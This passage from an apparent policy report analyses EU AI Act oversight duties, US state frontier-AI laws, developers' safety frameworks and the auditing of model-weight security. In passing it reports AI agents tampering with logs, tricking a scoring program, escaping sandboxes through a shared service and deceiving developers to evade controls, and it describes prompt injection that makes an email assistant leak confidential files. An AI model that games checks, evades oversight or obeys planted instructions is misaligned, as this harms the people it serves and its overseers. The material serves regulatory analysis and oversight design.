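Their "many-hands problem" is that responsibility, control and knowledge are spread so widely that no company sees the whole risk. In the case of the forwarded files, the developer knows how often its model obeys planted text, the builder knows which tools the assistant has, and the firm knows what is in its folders. But the builder or the firm could have prevented most of the damage without learning anything from the others, so the lack of a duty to prevent it matters more here than the lack of shared information.

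Gardhouse and colleagues criticise the light duties on deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, because deployers may have the most control over an agent in practice. But they say model providers have "far greater leverage" over misuse, since providers decide when to release new capabilities and who gets access. The email case supports placing duties on the builder and the deployer, because every customer was honest, so vetting them wouldn't have helped. When spies rent agents to attack other companies, the model provider is in a much better position to act.

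Gardhouse and colleagues also identify a gap in the oversight rules for high-risk systems. Article 14 requires providers to build in oversight measures or specify measures for deployers to carry out. Article 26 requires deployers to monitor the system and assign competent people to oversee it, but they find no clear duty for deployers to put the provider's measures into practice. On their reading, if a provider adds a setting that requires approval before files leave the company, and the deployer turns it off because it slows people down, the deployer may not have broken the law.

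This criticism is weaker for a single setting than for a complicated oversight system. Deployers of high-risk systems must take measures to use them according to the provider's instructions. If the instructions clearly say to keep the approval setting on, a firm that turns it off would struggle to show it followed them. Builders can therefore close part of the gap by writing clear instructions.

Their doubts about stop buttons are more convincing. Article 14 requires a way to stop a high-risk system "in a safe state", but the assistant needed less than a minute to send the files, and nobody can reliably recall an email from a stranger's mailbox. Requiring approval before the assistant sent the email would have helped far more.

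Gardhouse and colleagues want regulators to receive ongoing information about agents' behaviour and to pool what different companies know. If the same planted message reached 500 firms, each might see only its own leak, while a central body could recognise that the leaks came from one attack. Live access to agents' activity would be harder to justify because it could expose the contents of people's mailboxes. Short incident reports from developers and deployers would reveal less and still show the pattern.

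They suggest that governance should look beyond models to the tools, permissions and interfaces around them, and draw on contract law, tort law and financial regulation, but they leave the details to later work. The EU could start smaller by making a rule like the UK Code's Provision 2.6 binding on anyone who connects an agent to other systems, whatever its risk class. Since companies can define "functionality" broadly, the rule should also require approval before an agent sends confidential files to someone new.

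## What US state laws and developers' own frameworks require

California, New York and Illinois regulate the companies that train frontier models, so their laws wouldn't apply to the builder of the email assistant or to the engineering firm. The laws require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so how well a company must protect its weights depends mostly on what it wrote in its own framework.

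### Who the state laws cover

The three laws share most of their wording. California's came first, and AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces its text. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the amount at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. A developer is "large" if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

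New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, but lawmakers then replaced much of it with text from California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The replacement, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), became law on 27 March 2026 (LegiPlex, 2026). It exempts academic research and applies only to models with some connection to New York. California's law doesn't require a connection to the state, so it may reach developers based elsewhere, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

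Only large developers have to write a framework. A start-up that trains a model above the threshold but earns little must publish basic facts when it releases the model and report certain incidents. It doesn't have to describe how it protects the model's weights, even though they may be just as attractive to thieves. The penalties for failing to report also apply only to large developers.

### What a company must write about its weights

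Each framework must describe how the developer secures "unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". A model that copies its own weights is probably not a "party", but the framework must separately address the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

None of the laws defines "unreleased", but they define "deploy" as making a model available to others. The use of a different word suggests that the weights behind a public chatbot still count as unreleased.

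| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks from 1 January 2028 |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" security | "In detail" how it "handles" security | How it "approaches" security |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
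| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The laws set no minimum level of security. They don't mention encryption or access reviews, or specify which attackers a developer has to stop. A developer could probably comply in California by writing that it follows recognised industry standards for access control and encryption, but in New York it would have to explain what that means in practice.

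The laws require a company to follow the framework it publishes. If a company promises that two people will approve every copy of the weights, and an engineer makes a copy alone, the company has broken the law even if nobody steals anything. If it promises only "appropriate access controls", the same copy may not break the promise, so the laws give a cautious company a reason to promise little.

Companies may remove details from the published version to protect their security, which is sensible because potential thieves can read it. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. The fines are small for companies of this size. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest "large" developer, while fines under the AI Act can reach 3%.

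### When a theft is reportable

A stolen model is not, by itself, a reportable incident in any of the three states. Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to weights, or their modification or exfiltration, if it results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model, if it causes death or bodily injury
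- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

If criminals copied and sold a developer's best model, the three laws would not require the developer to report it until somebody was hurt. Even a $2 billion fall in the developer's market value would not trigger a report, because all three laws exclude lost equity from property damage.

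The second kind of incident only partly fills the gap. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", or evaded the control of its developer or user. If the gang's hackers directed the stolen model step by step and did $2 billion of damage to banks, the attack might not qualify, because humans were supervising the model.

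The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* lists harm from "loss of control of an agent" among the incidents developers must report in California. The law refers to loss of control of a frontier model and requires death or bodily injury. If an agent breaks into another company's systems without hurting anyone, the developer must report it only if the damage is catastrophic or the agent has deceived the developer.

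OpenAI's agents may have met that last condition in July 2026, when they tried to tamper with logs and trick a scoring program. The law exempts deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", but OpenAI was testing the agents' ability to hack, so the exemption probably does not apply. It is less clear whether the deception showed a "materially increased" risk of catastrophe. OpenAI could argue that agents looking for test answers were not close to causing one.

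New York's original bill was much broader. Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the bill made theft of model weights, unauthorised access to them or their "escape" reportable if the event gave demonstrable evidence of a higher risk of critical harm. Autonomous behaviour by a model, other than at a user's request, was reportable on the same condition. The National Law Review also lists unauthorised use of a frontier model. Lawmakers dropped all of these provisions when they rewrote the bill.

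| Event | Original New York bill | The three laws | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A gang copies the weights and nobody is hurt | Reportable if it shows a higher risk of critical harm | Not reportable | Report within 5 days |
| A death results from stolen weights | Reportable | Reportable | Reportable |
| An agent breaks into another company on its own and nobody is hurt | Reportable if it shows a higher risk of critical harm | Only if the damage is catastrophic or the agent deceives its developer | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious |
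| A hidden instruction makes an assistant leak one firm's files | Possibly, on the same condition | Not reportable | Report within 5 days if the breach is serious |

New York and Illinois give developers less time to report than the EU Code does, but a shorter deadline helps little if the event doesn't trigger it. The original bill's condition was reasonable, because theft of a model that could help build weapons raises the risk of serious harm. New York could restore part of that condition without a new law, since the office that administers the act may consider additional reporting requirements.

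California uses a slightly wider definition in its whistleblower rules, which also count an incident involving stolen weights if it causes property damage or loss. This affects only which employees those rules protect and creates no duty to report. The protection matters because employees may be the most likely source of information about a theft that the company can lawfully keep secret. Illinois also requires yearly audits from 2028. All three states require large developers to send summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

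### Injection and tools

None of the three laws mentions prompt injection or the misuse of tools, but a very large attack of this kind could count as a catastrophic risk. For example, the developer would have strong grounds to treat it as one if a planted instruction hijacked thousands of coding agents and caused $3 billion in damage.

Even then, the wording fits an agent that acts on its own better than one that a stranger has hijacked. A developer could argue that the attacker's instruction was "human intervention" in the agent's conduct, but that argument is weak if the attacker planted the text once and never watched the result. A hijacked agent has also arguably evaded its user's control, which is enough under the definition.

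The leak of 40 confidential files falls far below all of these thresholds. A large developer doesn't have to address it in its framework, and no company in the example would have to report it to a state.

### What federal law could change

Federal law could displace these requirements. California's act expressly does not apply where federal law preempts it or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal agency.

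The state laws also allow for a federal system. California and New York may let developers report incidents under an equivalent federal rule, though New York would still require copies of the reports. Illinois would accept compliance with federal rules in place of its whole act, if those rules require audits at least as strict as its own.

When he signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026, Governor JB Pritzker said that Congress and the president had "so far been unwilling" to pass similar legislation, according to the Springfield Business Journal. OpenAI supports the state laws as the basis of a de facto national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism" (MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*). One set of rules would be easier for developers to follow, but if Congress copied the state definition of an incident, developers nationwide would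 not have to report the theft of a frontier model unless somebody was hurt or another of the definition's narrow conditions applied.

### The pattern in developers' frameworks

The state laws let companies decide what to put in their frameworks, so the frameworks contain most of the promises. The first framework appeared in September 2023, well before any state required one. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write frameworks, and four more joined later.

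METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. Under most of them, the company names a dangerous capability, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and tests its models for it. When a model comes close to having that capability, the company protects the weights against more capable thieves and adds safeguards against misuse. If it can't do this well enough, it stops deploying or developing the model.

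The two kinds of protection depend on each other, because someone who steals a model's weights can train the model to stop refusing harmful requests, and a customer who can jailbreak the model can misuse it without stealing the weights.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 (all but Naver's) |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
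| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |

These numbers show only whether a framework mentions a topic. METR counts xAI among the eleven developers whose frameworks include security for model weights. But *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave xAI 0% for its security measures, because its framework mentions "appropriate information security standards" without describing any.

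### Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The three best-known frameworks differ most in how clearly they state the strength of security a dangerous model needs. This table describes the versions that both comparisons used:

| | Anthropic, version 2.2 | OpenAI, version 2 | Google DeepMind, version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks covered | Weapons of mass destruction, automated AI research, cyber operations | Biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Weapons of mass destruction, cyber, manipulation, automated AI research, misalignment |
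| What triggers stronger security | A "Capability Threshold" | "High" or "Critical" capability | A "Critical Capability Level" |
| How strong the security must be | Outcomes described for ASL-3; ASL-4 undefined | No sufficient level stated | Tied to RAND's security levels |

One of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. A higher threshold covered help for state weapons programmes. The framework described its ASL-2 security measures in six categories, including offices and suppliers, but for the next level, ASL-3, it gave only the outcomes security had to achieve. It didn't define the security required for ASL-4, the level for the models Anthropic considered most dangerous.

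Anthropic replaced this version in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped its pledge to pause development when its safeguards were inadequate, and that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This also weakens a security commitment, because pausing was the fallback if the company couldn't protect a dangerous model's weights.

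OpenAI's two capability levels, High and Critical, differ in when safeguards must be in place. A model with High capability needs security controls during development and safeguards against misuse before release. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards during development even if it never plans to release the model. Requiring protection during development suits the threat of theft, since the weights can be stolen from the start of training. But Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI only 10% for stating how strong its protection of weights must be, the lowest score they report on that criterion. OpenAI also measures a model's help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools available in 2021, so the threshold for High capability in that field doesn't rise as public AI models improve.

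Google DeepMind uses RAND's security levels more clearly because each level corresponds to a type of attacker. Its framework also explains why a level is necessary, such as to prevent a thief from using a stolen model to build more powerful ones. However, it describes stronger security as "recommended", which would be hard to enforce as a promise.

G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, mentions state attackers more plainly in its security goals than most other developers do in their frameworks. At one capability level, it aims to make it "highly unlikely" that a malicious individual or organisation could obtain the model's weights, and it lists state-sponsored attackers, organised crime and terrorists. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard, by contrast, does not cover sophisticated insiders.

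Both Anthropic's version 2.2 and OpenAI's framework let the company take its competitors' safeguards into account. Anthropic wrote that it might lower its requirements if another developer had equally dangerous models without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's contribution to the risk would be small. The EU Code's exemption for models less capable than open ones rests on similar reasoning, but Anthropic's clause could also apply when a rival poorly protects a closed model. If several companies had such a clause, each could cite the others' weak safeguards as a reason to lower its own requirements.

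### Where agents and injection fit

The frameworks mostly address agents by considering what a model can do by itself. OpenAI tracks long-range autonomy, autonomous replication and the undermining of safeguards. Google DeepMind has thresholds for "instrumental reasoning", but calls its misalignment thresholds exploratory and sets no acceptable level of risk for them. Stelling and colleagues found that measures against loss of control were the weakest part of companies' plans for treating risk, with a median score of 6%.

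Developers' frameworks cover jailbreaks under deployment safeguards, as the EU Code does. OpenAI lists resistance to jailbreaks as one aim of its safeguards, alongside usage monitoring and restricted access for vetted users. None of the twelve companies states a measurable limit, such as a maximum rate of successful jailbreaks.

Prompt injection does not fit easily into this structure, because an attacker can trick an assistant into forwarding invoices without stealing weights or needing a dangerous capability. A company can therefore comply fully with its framework and still sell an agent that follows instructions in hostile emails. The company may well defend its products against injection, but those defenses fall outside the framework that state law requires it to follow.

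### Scoring the promises

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0% (not mentioned) to 100% (exemplary) and marked down vague wording such as "may consider". They published the quotations and reasoning behind all 780 scores.

Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42 scored 24%, Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The median was 18%. The "peer ceiling" shows what a company would score if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve had adopted on each criterion:

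| Part of the framework | Median | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks, including how strong security must be | 17% | 28% |
| Treating risks, including the security measures themselves | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Overall | 18% | 51% |

The 28% ceiling for analysing risks looks too low. OpenAI alone scored 28% in that part, but G42 scored 90% to OpenAI's 10% on how clearly it defined the required security, so combining the best provisions should give more than 28%. The overall 51% is the average of the four ceilings, so it is probably too low as well. This strengthens the study's main point that companies could improve a great deal by copying one another.

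Scores for security measures ranged from 0% to 74%, more widely than for any other kind of safeguard. Amazon scored highest because its framework has nearly three pages on security and names specific encryption standards, including one with 256-bit keys, the strength that the EU Code requires. Microsoft scored 49%, and Anthropic and OpenAI scored 40% each. Meta scored 75% for stating how secure its models must be, but only 10% for its security measures, because its framework says little about how it would reach that level of security.

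Evidence that the measures would work was weaker still. Amazon scored 50% because it verifies some of its controls with formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about software. Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less.

### Whether the scoring is fair

The study doesn't reliably show whose weights are safest. It covers only the frameworks, so a company with excellent security and a short document scores badly. It also measures whether a promise exists, not how good it is. G42's 90% is an example of this problem. A promise to keep out state-sponsored attackers may be much harder to keep than to write, because even work on the SL5 standard has not yet settled how to stop the most capable states.

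Companies have more reason to keep secrets about security than about other subjects, since publishing where their keys are or how their alarms work could help attackers. But Amazon probably didn't help thieves by naming its encryption standards, and a company can also name the attackers it means to stop without helping them, so low scores for unclear security goals are fair.

The benchmark is also very demanding. Airlines and nuclear operators have had decades to develop their practices, and Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. A score of 18% therefore doesn't mean a company does 18% of what it should. The peer ceiling is a fairer comparison because it includes only provisions that at least one AI company has already adopted. But adopting a provision here means writing it down, which is easier than carrying it out.

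All six researchers worked on the study at SaferAI, which helped write G42's framework. G42's third place therefore deserves some caution, although the researchers disclose the connection and anyone can check their reasoning. Other judgements also affect the rankings. This study puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind, while AI Lab Watch, which considers more than frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

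Developers can also change their commitments after they are scored, or break them. Stelling and colleagues gave version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy 50% for its commitments to pause, but the company's current policy might score lower. xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, despite having committed to share its test results. It also removed specific capability thresholds that were in a draft of its framework, after Grok 4 had exceeded the draft's thresholds on cyber tests.

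The scoring is much fairer as a measure of what outsiders can hold a company to. State law punishes a large developer for breaking its own framework, but an attorney general cannot easily prove that a company broke a promise to do what is "appropriate". In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework separate from its scaling policy, and Stelling and colleagues considered the scaling policy more comprehensive. If only the compliance document counts as the framework under California's law, Anthropic may not be fined for breaking a promise that appears only in the scaling policy, though it could still be fined for a materially misleading statement about that promise.

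A company that copied Amazon's three pages would raise its score but also give the state more promises to enforce, which discourages companies from being candid. The states could fix this by requiring every framework to name the attackers it is meant to stop and the main controls against them, as the EU Code does.

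## How anyone checks that the measures work

A company that promises to encrypt its weights may still leave an unencrypted copy on a forgotten test server. Under the EU Code, the company's own staff will usually do the checks for such copies.

Appendix 4.5 requires signatories to obtain assurance, meaning evidence that their security mitigations exist and meet the Security Goal. Samwald and colleagues list seven ways to get it:

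| Measure | What it checks | Qualifier |
|---|---|---|
| Regular independent external security reviews | Whether the mitigations work | "if internal expertise is inadequate"; "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks" |
| Frequent red-teaming | Access to networks and buildings, and other gaps | "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks" |
| Competitive bug bounties | Software that faces the public | "as appropriate to mitigate systemic risks" |
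| Periodic personnel integrity testing | Defences against insiders | None |
| Secure channels for outsiders to report problems | Whatever outsiders notice | None |
| Intrusion detection on all networks and devices | Suspicious activity | None |
| A security team that handles alerts and incidents | The response to attacks | None |

In red-teaming, testers simulate attacks, for example by trying to enter a data centre with a copied badge. A bug bounty pays outsiders who find and report flaws, such as a hole in a login page. The Code doesn't explain integrity testing, but a company might have someone pose as a rival's recruiter, offer an engineer EUR 50,000 for a checkpoint and see whether she reports it.

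Since "appropriate" here means suitable and necessary, a signatory with a valuable model could hardly skip red-teaming altogether, but it still decides how often counts as "frequent".

The condition on outside reviews is a bigger problem. It excuses companies with enough in-house expertise, but the main reason to bring in outsiders is their independence. A skilled internal team may have designed the system it is checking, or may hesitate to tell executives that a launch has to wait. The largest developers can also afford the best security staff, so the condition is most likely to excuse the companies whose weights are worth the most. OpenAI had plenty of expertise in June 2026, when its staff let the cybersecurity tests continue after an alert.

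Measure 8.1 partly compensates for this by having signatories assign someone, such as a head of internal audit, to give the board or a similar body assurance about how the company manages systemic risk. That person doesn't report on their own work but is still an employee, and outside assurance is again required only "as appropriate".

### Outsiders test behaviour by default

Appendix 3.5 of the Code requires independent outsiders to evaluate the model's behaviour for systemic risk, with two exceptions. The first covers a model that is similar to, or safer than, one that already counts as safe. The second covers a signatory that searched early for a qualified evaluator and found none, for instance after a public call open for 20 business days. That signatory must treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

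| | Evaluations of behaviour | Reviews of security |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders | Required, with two exceptions | Required only if internal expertise is inadequate |
| Their qualifications | Expertise in the risk, experience with evaluations, secure systems of their own | Not specified |
| Their access and time | Adequate access and information; 20 business days suit most evaluations | Not specified |
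| If no outsider took part | The signatory must justify this to the AI Office | No specific explanation required |

A developer must let outsiders test whether its model would help someone make a nerve agent, but it may rely on its own staff to judge whether a criminal group could steal the model and remove its safeguards to get the same help.

One argument for this difference is that a reviewer who learns where the keys are and which alarms work could become an insider threat. Another is that outside evaluators can cause accidents. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's digital chief, included independent evaluators among the organisations that had lost control of agents in 2026.

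People who evaluate a model's behaviour may receive the version with the fewest safeguards, which is almost as sensitive as what security reviewers would see. To manage that risk, the Code requires these evaluators to have proper information security and to protect confidential information. The same conditions would work for security reviewers. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that companies already share secrets with penetration testers and financial auditors under controlled terms. The drafters could have made outside security reviews the default, as they did outside evaluations of behaviour, with the same exceptions.

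### What the AI Office and the public see

Measure 7.3 requires the Model Report to describe the Security Goal, all the security mitigations and how they meet the goal. For model evaluations, the same measure requires the signatory to give the AI Office not just a description but all relevant results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, with more on request.

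There is no equivalent for security tests. A signatory could report that it attacks its own network every quarter without disclosing that the testers reached the weights twice. That omission would be hard to reconcile with its duty to explain how the mitigations meet the goal, but the AI Office might never learn of it. The Office can request records of the signatory's processes and key decisions, which would probably include red-team findings, but it has to know what to ask for.

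Measure 7.4 also requires the Model Report to include any available reports from outside security reviewers, as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow. A contract that forbids a reviewer to share findings could therefore keep an unfavorable report out.

The AI Office may also receive the description of a model's security after the model is released. If it considers a signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory may submit an interim Model Report first and the full report up to 15 business days late. The interim report must explain why the risks are acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape, but it doesn't have to describe the security mitigations. A model could therefore be on sale for three weeks before the AI Office reads how the developer protects it.

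The public sees much less, because Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Signatories may remove anything that would weaken their security or reveal commercial secrets. The rest is a high-level description, and a sentence such as "we encrypt our weights and restrict access to them" might be enough. A reader couldn't tell from that sentence whether anyone outside the company had checked the measures.

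### The first information requests

Reports give two dates for the Commission's first information requests, 24 and 29 August 2026. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported on the requests on 26 August.

Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers secure their models and physical infrastructure, and above all how they prevent humans or AI from stealing a model. It also wanted to know how much access outside evaluators get, what companies do with safety recommendations from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of their models after release. In asking about recommendations, the Commission went further than Appendix 4.5, which doesn't expressly require a company to fix what a reviewer finds.

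It is unclear how many companies had to answer the questions about theft. Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, cites a Commission spokesman as saying more than 30 companies had received requests about safety, security and training. Euractiv and Mondaq link that number only to requests about copyright and training data. Virkkunen said the Commission hadn't sent the security questions to every provider, because it was already in close contact with some of them.

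Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, says the document was titled "Simple request for information". Companies are legally required to answer, but Euractiv reports that the Commission would send a second request before fining anyone for silence. Inaccurate or misleading answers can also lead to fines, according to Mondaq.

When Virkkunen named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients in October, she warned that competition could push some companies to release products they hadn't tested enough, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026). On 9 October, she met the scientific panel that advises the AI Office. One of its members is Yoshua Bengio, who also helped draft the EU Code.

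ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that by early November the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing their answers. On 6 November, the Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic more specific questions, including how many incidents had occurred and which took place in Europe. Virkkunen said that both companies had reported incidents to the AI Office, as the law requires. But the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. One reason, she said, was that companies don't always know what their agents are doing.

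This is the best evidence so far against relying on companies' own reports, because even an honest company can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed.

In November, Virkkunen spoke of investigations as a step the Commission could still take, although some newspapers described the October questions as an investigation. The Commission had announced no fine by early December.

The AI Office has also opened ways for others to report what companies don't. Mätzler lists a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for companies that build on others' models. The whistleblower tool may be the most useful for security, since an engineer can report that nobody has checked the weight registry for a year before a theft happens. The builder of an email assistant could use the complaint tool if a developer had hidden how often its model follows planted instructions.

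### Models that are still in testing

Many of the 2026 incidents involved models being tested, which the AI Act may not cover. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises this doubt. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers dispute the Act's reach, with some arguing that it covers only models already on the market.

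A Commission official told Punto Informatico that the Commission won't apply the rules during testing, but that they will apply if a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

If the rules apply only once a model has affected the market, this makes some sense for a break-out but would leave a large gap for theft. The controls in Appendices 4.2 and 4.3 protect "unreleased" weights, and a model may spend months in testing before its release. Nobody would check how well the weights were protected until a thief had used the model in the market.

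The official was probably thinking of runaway agents, so it would be unfair to read the statement as giving up on theft. The EU Code is also evidence against that reading, since Commitment 6 applies "along the entire model lifecycle" and Recital (a) expressly includes development before a model goes on the market. Signatories have therefore promised to protect prototypes, and the AI Office can ask them how they do it. It would find this harder with Meta or DeepSeek, which haven't signed.

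### Who reads the answers

Estimates of the staff who supervise the most capable models range from 35 to a little over 40:

| Source | Staff for the most capable models | Other details |
|---|---|---|
| Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* | Over 40 | More than 140 in the whole AI Office |
| tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama* | 37 | No permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025 |
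| Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* | 36 | |
| Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis* | About 35 | Probably needs more than 150 |

Virkkunen gave the highest figure in a reply to a member of the European Parliament, and said that most of these people had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. AsiaOne's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reported on 31 July that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. These may be the same people, since the number is so close to the others.

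A team of 37 people could test roughly 34 models a year, which might be nearly all the important ones, but they would have no time for anything else, such as reading Model Reports, following up incidents or checking anyone's security. This estimate assumes that each person works 220 days a year and that three people spend 20 business days, the period the EU Code considers appropriate for most evaluations, on each of the four risks that every signatory must assess. One model would therefore take 240 working days.

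Dagens PS reports that hiring is slow, mainly because AI companies pay far more than the EU's rigid salary scales allow. Matthieu Delescluse, who has headed the unit since January 2026, is a long-serving EU official with a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety, according to tportal. The AI Office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support its testing. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission still faces criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

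More work on security would also mean less work on other risks. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology warns in Dagens PS against spending all enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control because those risks make headlines. This is a good reason to have someone other than the AI Office do the routine security checks.

The Office's powers are also better suited to checking how a model behaves than how well it is secured. Mondaq describes two main tools for models, requests for information and the Office's own evaluations. An evaluation can reveal that a model is easy to jailbreak, but prompting the model cannot show whether the developer keeps its encryption keys on a secure chip. Mondaq mentions inspections of premises only for AI systems that the Office supervises directly. The Office therefore depends largely on documents the developer supplies to check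 how its weights are protected, unless someone independent has inspected the premises.

### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose that independent auditors check the measures. They define frontier AI auditing as rigorous verification of developers' safety and security claims by third parties with deep, secure access to non-public information. Auditors would also compare a company's practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. Information security, including model theft, is one of the four kinds of risk they would cover.

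Most outside assessments today rely on public information and public products. Assessors can find a jailbreak this way, but they can learn almost nothing about weight security. When a developer grants deeper access, it usually does so under a private contract, and it can strongly influence when the assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes.

To show how much confidence an audit deserves, Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels:

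| Level | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice; relies heavily on information from the company | Recommended starting point for all frontier developers |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, a view of the whole company | Recommended soon for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken for granted | Not yet feasible |
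| AAL-4 | Can rule out material deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

To check the registry of devices that store weights, for example, an auditor who relies mainly on the company might read the registry and interview the person who maintains it. With AAL-2 access, she might choose some servers herself and check whether they hold copies missing from the registry. To rule out deception, she would need to know that the company had no hidden servers, which nobody can yet establish.

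A signatory whose own staff do all the checks under Appendix 4.5 wouldn't reach even the first level, because the levels describe third-party audits.

Checking the whole company is especially important for security. Brundage and colleagues warn that a rigorous test of one component can mislead if people treat it as a test of the company. For example, OpenAI's sandboxes would have passed a test that checked only for direct internet access, but the agents escaped through a shared service.

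An audit finding can also become misleading within days or weeks, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it remains valid, with automated monitoring between audits. Under the EU Code, signatories normally update the Model Reports on their most capable models at least every six months. Six months is a reasonable interval for checking staff vetting but far too long for checking a network that engineers change every day.

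Some of the paper's contributors work for organisations that assess or insure AI and could benefit from more audits, such as METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company. But Bengio, Markus Anderljung and Anka Reuel, who drafted the EU Code, also contributed. They may not endorse every claim in the paper, but their involvement suggests that even the Code's drafters see room for stronger checks.

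### Whether security can have a pass mark

Critics often complain that security rules don't define a passing result. The EU Code requires mitigations that meet the Security Goal but doesn't specify what result would prove that they do. Defenders usually reply that any fixed test would soon be out of date and that companies would learn to pass it without becoming safer.

A signatory could test its security by hiring a red team as strong as the non-state attacker defined in the Code's glossary, then reporting how far the team got and how long the defenders took to notice. This would cost up to EUR 1 million, which is 0.005% of annual revenue for a company with revenue of EUR 20 billion.

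A failed attack would still prove little. Suppose that a real attack of this kind succeeds with probability *p*. The chance that *n* independent red teams all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If this must be at least 5% for the result to be plausible, *p* could be as high as 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*):

| Red teams, all of which failed | Highest plausible success rate of a real attack |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
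| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |

Ten failed red-team attempts to steal the weights, at a cost of up to EUR 10 million, would still be compatible with a one-in-four chance that the next gang succeeds. Red-teaming is therefore much better at finding weaknesses than at proving that none exist. Testing each layer separately would reveal more for the same money. For example, the company could give the testers an engineer's password and see whether they can reach the keys, then give them a server and see whether anyone notices when they copy a large file.

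The AI Office should require such tests as minimum evidence, but not treat a good result as proof that the measures work. It would also need to see the failures, and Measure 7.3 doesn't clearly require their disclosure.

### Too few assessors, too much secrecy

Brundage and colleagues say the supply of auditors must grow fast without a drop in quality. A rule that required every developer to hire an auditor immediately might produce many weak audits. They suggest accrediting auditors and creating a body to supervise them, as the United States has done for the auditors of listed companies.

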